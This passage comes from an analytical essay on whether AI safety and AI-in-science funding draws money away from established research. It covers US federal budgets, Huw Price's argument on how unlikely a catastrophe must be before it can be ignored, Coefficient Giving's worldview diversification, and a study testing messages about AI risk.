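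In July 2026 the White House announced commitments of nearly $5 billion connected with the mission. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that, on the same day, Kratsios told the House Science Committee that federal funding for science as a whole was set to fall in 2027. A scientist who heard both announcements might easily have concluded that the government was moving money from other research to AI.

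That may be partly true, but Genesis pays for the use of AI in science, and much of that science is established research. Its list of 26 challenges includes energy and basic discovery as well as national security. A physicist who uses an AI model to design a better magnet is still doing physics. Relabeling is also as likely here as it was with "nano", so other fields will probably have lost less than the amount spent on AI.

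The most direct accusation of diversion concerns a separate White House program, "Grand Research Challenges". Lofgren and her fellow Democrat George Whitesides, citing an article in *Nature*, wrote to Kratsios in August that the program was taking $300 million from NSF's budget for mathematics and the physical sciences. That would be about 4% of NSF's research money, and a larger share of what mathematicians and physicists receive. At the July hearing, Lofgren had asked about nearly $1 billion that she believed officials were taking back from NSF's research divisions.

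Kratsios answered, "I'm not familiar with those details, I would refer you to NSF." According to FedScoop, he then talked about the need to direct spending toward "grand challenges". He denied that his office was involved in individual grant decisions. The two Democrats called his testimony evasive and demanded a briefing with a breakdown of where the program's money was coming from.

Lofgren and Whitesides are political opponents of the administration, and their letter relies partly on unnamed sources, but they describe a specific transfer. If it happened as they say, it would be clear diversion, since Congress had already given the money to NSF and those fields would otherwise have had it. It is less clear that AI would benefit. *Nature* mentioned AI funding in its headline, but Lofgren and Whitesides do not explain in the letter what the program would pay for or who would receive the money.

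### What would go to safety

Among these budgets, only NIST's request for 2027 might move money from established research to AI safety research. Of the $17 million increase for AI, $16 million is for the testing center. About $11 million of that would help it evaluate American and foreign AI systems for their abilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. These tests count as safety research here because they can find dangerous abilities. The other $5 million, less of which is likely to help prevent a catastrophe, would pay for research and published evaluations of advanced models, and for promoting AI that protects "free speech and American values".

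If Congress approved the whole request and the center's increase came entirely from funding for quantum technology and biotechnology, those fields would lose $16 million. That would matter to the affected laboratories, but it is about 0.3 percent of the $5 billion that the White House announced for AI in science, which may cover several years.

Attention to AI risk may not be the main reason for the center's increase. NIST justified the increase as a way to speed up innovation and secure America's "technological and marketplace dominance". GovExec (2026) had already described the center's security analyses of leading models as part of the administration's wider technology agenda. The request also came out five months before the alarm of September 2026. An official who cared only about beating China could have supported the same tests, because a model is easier to sell once the government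 has checked that it is secure.

NSF's $20 million safety program with Open Philanthropy is a better example of public money spent mainly because of the risks, and a donor paid for a quarter of it. The larger government AI programs are meant to promote growth, scientific progress and national power. Researchers who lost money to those programs would have lost it even if nobody had warned that AI might cause human extinction.

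Congress has not yet decided on the 2027 request. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI and quantum research as well as weather and climate research and NSF's core programs. Senators have proposed a modest increase for NSF, AIP reported, while the House has taken a different approach. Current funding runs out on December 11, 2026.

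## How funders and researchers weigh the worry

Officials justified those budgets mainly by growth and national power, so they did not have to say how likely a catastrophe must be before it deserves research money. Philosophers and private donors have discussed that threshold more openly, partly because they had to defend their interest in dangers that others thought far-fetched.

### How likely a catastrophe has to be

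The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argued in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a disaster would be, the closer to impossible it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Price began with the consequences of mistakes, drawing on the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms examine many people who turn out to be fine, because missing a heart attack could kill someone. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person. Wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction could kill eight billion people, so Price put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to dismiss it. He did not say whether AI would cause a disaster, but he argued that the editors of *Nature*, who wanted people to stop talking about "AI doomsday", could not have been certain enough that it wouldn't.

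The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen puts the burden of proof on those who warn of the danger. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out his argument that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof, and that the claim that AI will destroy humanity is both extraordinary and untestable. He and Price are partly answering different questions, since Andreessen asks whether anyone has shown that the danger is real and Price asks whether it is worth taking seriously. A research funder's position is closer to Price's, because research is how anyone would find the proof that Andreessen wants.

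Price suggested, as a very crude upper limit, that people should accept no more risk from AI than from commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. The comparison is loose because airlines repeat the same flights and can count the crashes.

His other example, the space shuttle *Challenger*, shows how far estimates can differ. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. If people working on the same machine could disagree by a factor of 1,000, estimates for AI systems that nobody has built yet could be even less reliable.

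In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp object to relying on estimates of AI risk because they come from expert opinion, not from repeated trials like the odds of a coin toss. They also object to multiplying a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly endless number of future people, which makes any present concern look trivial. Price answers the first objection by saying that funders have to use rough estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. The second objection has less force against him, because his argument needs only the eight billion people alive now.

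A harder objection is that people could make the same claim about many speculative dangers. If tiny chances count, anyone can demand money by describing a terrible enough disaster, a problem known as "Pascal's mugging". Price thought this point reasonable in general but irrelevant to AI, where the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. In other cases, he would rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning.

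Researchers in other fields have already started to use this kind of reasoning. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (Price, 2026) defends research on the speculative hypothesis that consciousness involves new physics. Price thinks the hypothesis is fairly likely, but adds that odds a thousand times lower would still justify research, unless the problem of Pascal's mugging greatly reduces the weight such odds deserve. Price has his own interest in unpopular science, and in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022) he described following cold fusion for ten years as a case of "maverick science" relevant to extreme risks.

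Two pieces of Price's advice conflict in the case of molecular nanotechnology. By Price's rule, Richard Smalley needed to be almost certain before telling people to ignore self-replicating machines, and his letters to Drexler contained no experiment that could justify such confidence. But Price also advised listening to experts, and Smalley was a Nobel Prize–winning chemist. The two pieces of advice conflict less over AI, because many leading AI researchers share the concern. Price's argument gives much less support to a field that researchers in neighboring fields reject.

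### From a low bar to a budget

Price accepted that limited money forces choices, but he did not say how much a risk should get. A rough calculation shows why this matters. *Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations for the Next Few Years* (Berger and Oehlsen, 2023) cites GiveWell's estimate that its top charities prevent a death for around $5,000. Suppose a research program would reduce the chance of human extinction by a hundredth of its current level, say from 1% to 0.99%. The table shows what the program would be worth at $5,000 per death prevented, counting only people alive today.

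| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected deaths prevented | Value at $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 8 | $40,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 8,000 | $40 million |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 800,000 | $4 billion |

A danger that barely clears Price's bar would therefore justify a short study, while a 1% danger could justify billions. So the low bar itself poses little threat to established research. A greater threat is that a funder overestimates the probability of the danger or wrongly assumes that research will reduce it. For AI, nobody can measure either the probability or how much research would lower it.

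Alexander Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving, defended its early AI grants in similar terms. In the interview *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), he recalled thinking of AI as "a low probability, but a really big outcome" and said that the early bets had "aged really well". That is some evidence of good judgment, but a funder who supports work on several unlikely dangers will naturally talk most about the one that came to look serious.

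### Dividing one fortune

Coefficient has tried not to let a single calculation decide all its giving. Karnofsky explained the method in *Worldview Diversification* (2016), when the organization was called the Open Philanthropy Project. He defined a "worldview" as a set of debatable beliefs that favors one kind of giving. For example, he estimated that campaigns against cages could improve a hen's life by the equivalent of one full year for about a cent, while a malaria charity needed about $100 to save a year of human life. The campaigns should seem 10,000 times better to someone who values the two years equally and worthless to someone who thinks hens don't matter, and more data on hens or malaria won't settle the disagreement.

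Karnofsky considered putting all the money into the cause that seemed best, since a donor, unlike an investor, cannot go bankrupt by backing the wrong one. But he thought causes such as AI risk would soon run short of good projects, so ten times the money might do only twice as much good.

Suppose a donor has ten units of money to divide among ten worldviews. The first unit given to the best worldview does 5 units of good, and the first unit given to any other does 1. Spreading the money evenly does 14 units of good. Giving it all to the best worldview does only 10, because returns diminish and ten units do just twice as much good as the first. In this example, spreading is better unless the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others. Karnofsky accepted that the argument for spreading fails when one option is vastly better.

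His second argument was about fairness. People with different values might agree, before they know which of them will be rich, that whoever gets the fortune should spend some of it on the others' causes. The rich person would give up at most half of the good the whole fortune could do by his own standards, while the others would gain a great deal by theirs.

The current version of Coefficient Giving's policy, *Worldview Diversification*, names four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. Under it, the organization generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview, without converting them all to a common measure. Scientific research can therefore receive funding without evidence that it prevents more deaths than AI safety research.

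Open Philanthropy has also published rough minimums. In 2018, it expected to recommend at least half of its available capital for causes that affect the long-term future, including catastrophic risks. *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, forecast at least $50 million a year for scientific research over about five years. This forecast is the closest parallel in the AI case to the promise that Congress made to NIH, but the donors were free to change it and to put everything above the minimum into AI.

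### The cut of 2023 and the surge of 2026

The method faced a test in 2023, when Open Philanthropy cut its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $350 million the year before to $100 million a year for three years. Berger and Oehlsen said the organization's available assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021, and it had found better projects elsewhere in health and wellbeing. They said it had also found more to fund in catastrophic risks, so it planned to spend less on health and wellbeing than it had expected. In *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025), Coefficient again listed "shifting allocations in our portfolio" among the causes.

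Spending on catastrophic risks, including AI, probably took some money from global health. GiveWell (2023) wrote that the new amount was roughly what it had expected that April but less than it had expected a couple of years earlier. It also expected to find more good projects than it could fund. Nobody has published how much each reason contributed to the cut. It is also unclear whether public attention to AI mattered, since Berger and Oehlsen mentioned only unspecified "events in the world".

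Open Philanthropy's research funding was better protected than its funding for GiveWell's charities, such as those that provide bed nets. Berger and Oehlsen explained that these charities can absorb large sums without becoming much less effective, and that other donors already pay for the best of their work. The last dollar given to GiveWell therefore tends to be only just worth giving, and is the first to be cut when Open Philanthropy raises its standards. By contrast, Open Philanthropy had already promised its own program staff about 75% of the health and wellbeing money it planned to spend directly in 2024. Research on diseases of the poor was one of the newer programs that had raised the standard for funding GiveWell.

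In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving raised the year's commitment from $175 million to $1 billion in a "one-off surge". It did so mainly because it expected much more money from donors in future years. A secondary reason was that AI might make the world so much richer that poor countries would need less help later, so the prospect of AI transforming the world favored spending more on malaria now. In *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, Dalva complained that the money would do more good in AI and several other fields.

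Dividing money by worldview has kept global health in the budget but has not kept its share steady. The comparisons behind these decisions are also uncertain. In 2025, Coefficient and GiveWell each estimated the value of a sample of the other's grants. Their estimates for GiveWell's grants were close, but Coefficient rated its own grants about three times as highly as GiveWell did. Coefficient guessed that it was mildly biased toward its own work and gave GiveWell slightly more than its own calculations suggested.

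### Who picks the projects

How a funder chooses projects also affects how much established researchers can lose. If an agency sets aside 20 of its 100 units for a speculative field, the direct loss to other researchers is capped at 20 units, but they lose all 20 even if the field's proposals are poor. In an open competition, speculative proposals have to beat established ones, and skeptical reviewers may reject them all. But if the subject becomes fashionable, speculative work could win any share of the money.

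In 2005, the microbiologists wanted the same panels to judge biodefense and basic research. This would have tested the quality of biodefense proposals, but it could not have returned money reserved for biodefense to basic research. NSF's safety program with Open Philanthropy was a compromise that reserved money for safety research but let NSF choose the winners as usual. Reserved money is least threatening to other research when an outside donor supplies it, as Open Philanthropy partly did for this program.

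Most of Coefficient's AI grants involve neither method. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post from inside the organization, says staff assess proposals, renew and expand earlier grants, and help create groups they think are missing. Coefficient Giving says a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator, and the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute took 12 days from the first conversation. Ordinary peer review would be much slower, but it would let outside scientists look for mistakes. The House members who criticized NIST's plans in 2023 wanted that kind of scrutiny for AI safety research.

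When a funder's staff choose grants, established researchers have the advantage of not competing with AI projects in the same round. According to the post, when Coefficient has too few staff to assess AI projects, the money usually stays in an account for another year. It would not have gone to an established field such as chemistry in the meantime.

### Publicity before results

Muehlhauser's report on cryonics and nanotechnology suggested that early publicity for a field can turn scientists in neighboring fields against it. People in AI safety have since cited it as a possible warning to those who want to build a mass movement.

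A broader comparison gives the warning some support. Snodin and his colleague Megan Kinniment studied ten fields trying to develop a technology, including fusion power, RNA vaccines and Drexler's version of nanotechnology. They recorded 29 possible influences on each field and judged when, if ever, it could attract money and researchers without depending on a few backers. Eight fields reached that point, and wide public awareness did not seem necessary for doing so. The two that failed, Drexler's nanotechnology and a program to reverse aging, lacked prototypes and met resistance from mainstream scientists.

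The evidence is thin, because the researchers usually spent only 10–20 hours on each field and relied mostly on Wikipedia and web searches. Snodin also warned that the results could not establish causes. Still, the history of cultured meat suggests that the timing of publicity matters. A plan for large-scale production got plenty of media attention in 2005, but the Dutch government cut its funding a few years later. In 2013, Mark Post served a cultured hamburger at a televised tasting, which greatly increased public awareness. By then he had a product to show, and about 30 laboratories were already working on cultured meat.

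The case for publicity now is that AI safety may not have time to develop slowly. The eight successful fields took a median of 18 years, but Oehlsen wrote in September 2026 that AI might transform the world within the next few years. People who want laws on AI also need the support of voters and legislators, whereas cryonicists needed the help of cryobiologists. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argued that if the public stays out of the debate, technology companies and their lobbyists will largely decide the policy.

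Publicity could still make other AI researchers less sympathetic to the field, especially if they think the publicity threatens their grants. It isn't clear how many think so. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts about the danger itself, and researchers can doubt the danger without fearing for their funding. Robert Atkinson warned in 2015 that alarm could dry up AI funding, but his warning came from a think tank, so it is weak evidence of what researchers believed.

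### Eighteen messages about AI

Trippenbach and his colleagues wanted a public movement but doubted that talk of extinction would create one. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages, and saw each message about three times on average.

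Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Those about extinction did worst overall and were worst or second-worst for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth. The team noted that Google searches for "AI regulation" had stayed near zero until August 2025, when news of suicides linked to chatbots spread.

The test measured which messages people preferred and didn't require them to act, such as by signing a petition or calling a legislator. Because people could only choose among messages, the results don't show whether the extinction messages had any effect on their own. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One odd sentence about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and badly worded messages could have lowered the average for extinction in the same way. The result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines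 about extinction make people more worried, since a worried person may still find unemployment a better reason to act.

The paper's authors work in advocacy and related fields: two at the Seismic Foundation, one at the campaign agency Blue State, and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They wrote that early warnings of mortal danger had moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction to rank last in the test. But Seismic's earlier surveys had pointed to jobs and relationships as the best themes, and the test supported the strategy Seismic favored.

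If campaigners followed this advice and governments responded with research money, researchers who study AI's effects on workers and children would probably benefit first. Critics had feared that attention to AI risk would hurt this kind of research on present harms. Trippenbach and his colleagues hoped the campaigns would also lead to independent audits and safety tests before release, which could help prevent a catastrophe. They acknowledged that a campaign might instead stall after winning age limits for chatbots.
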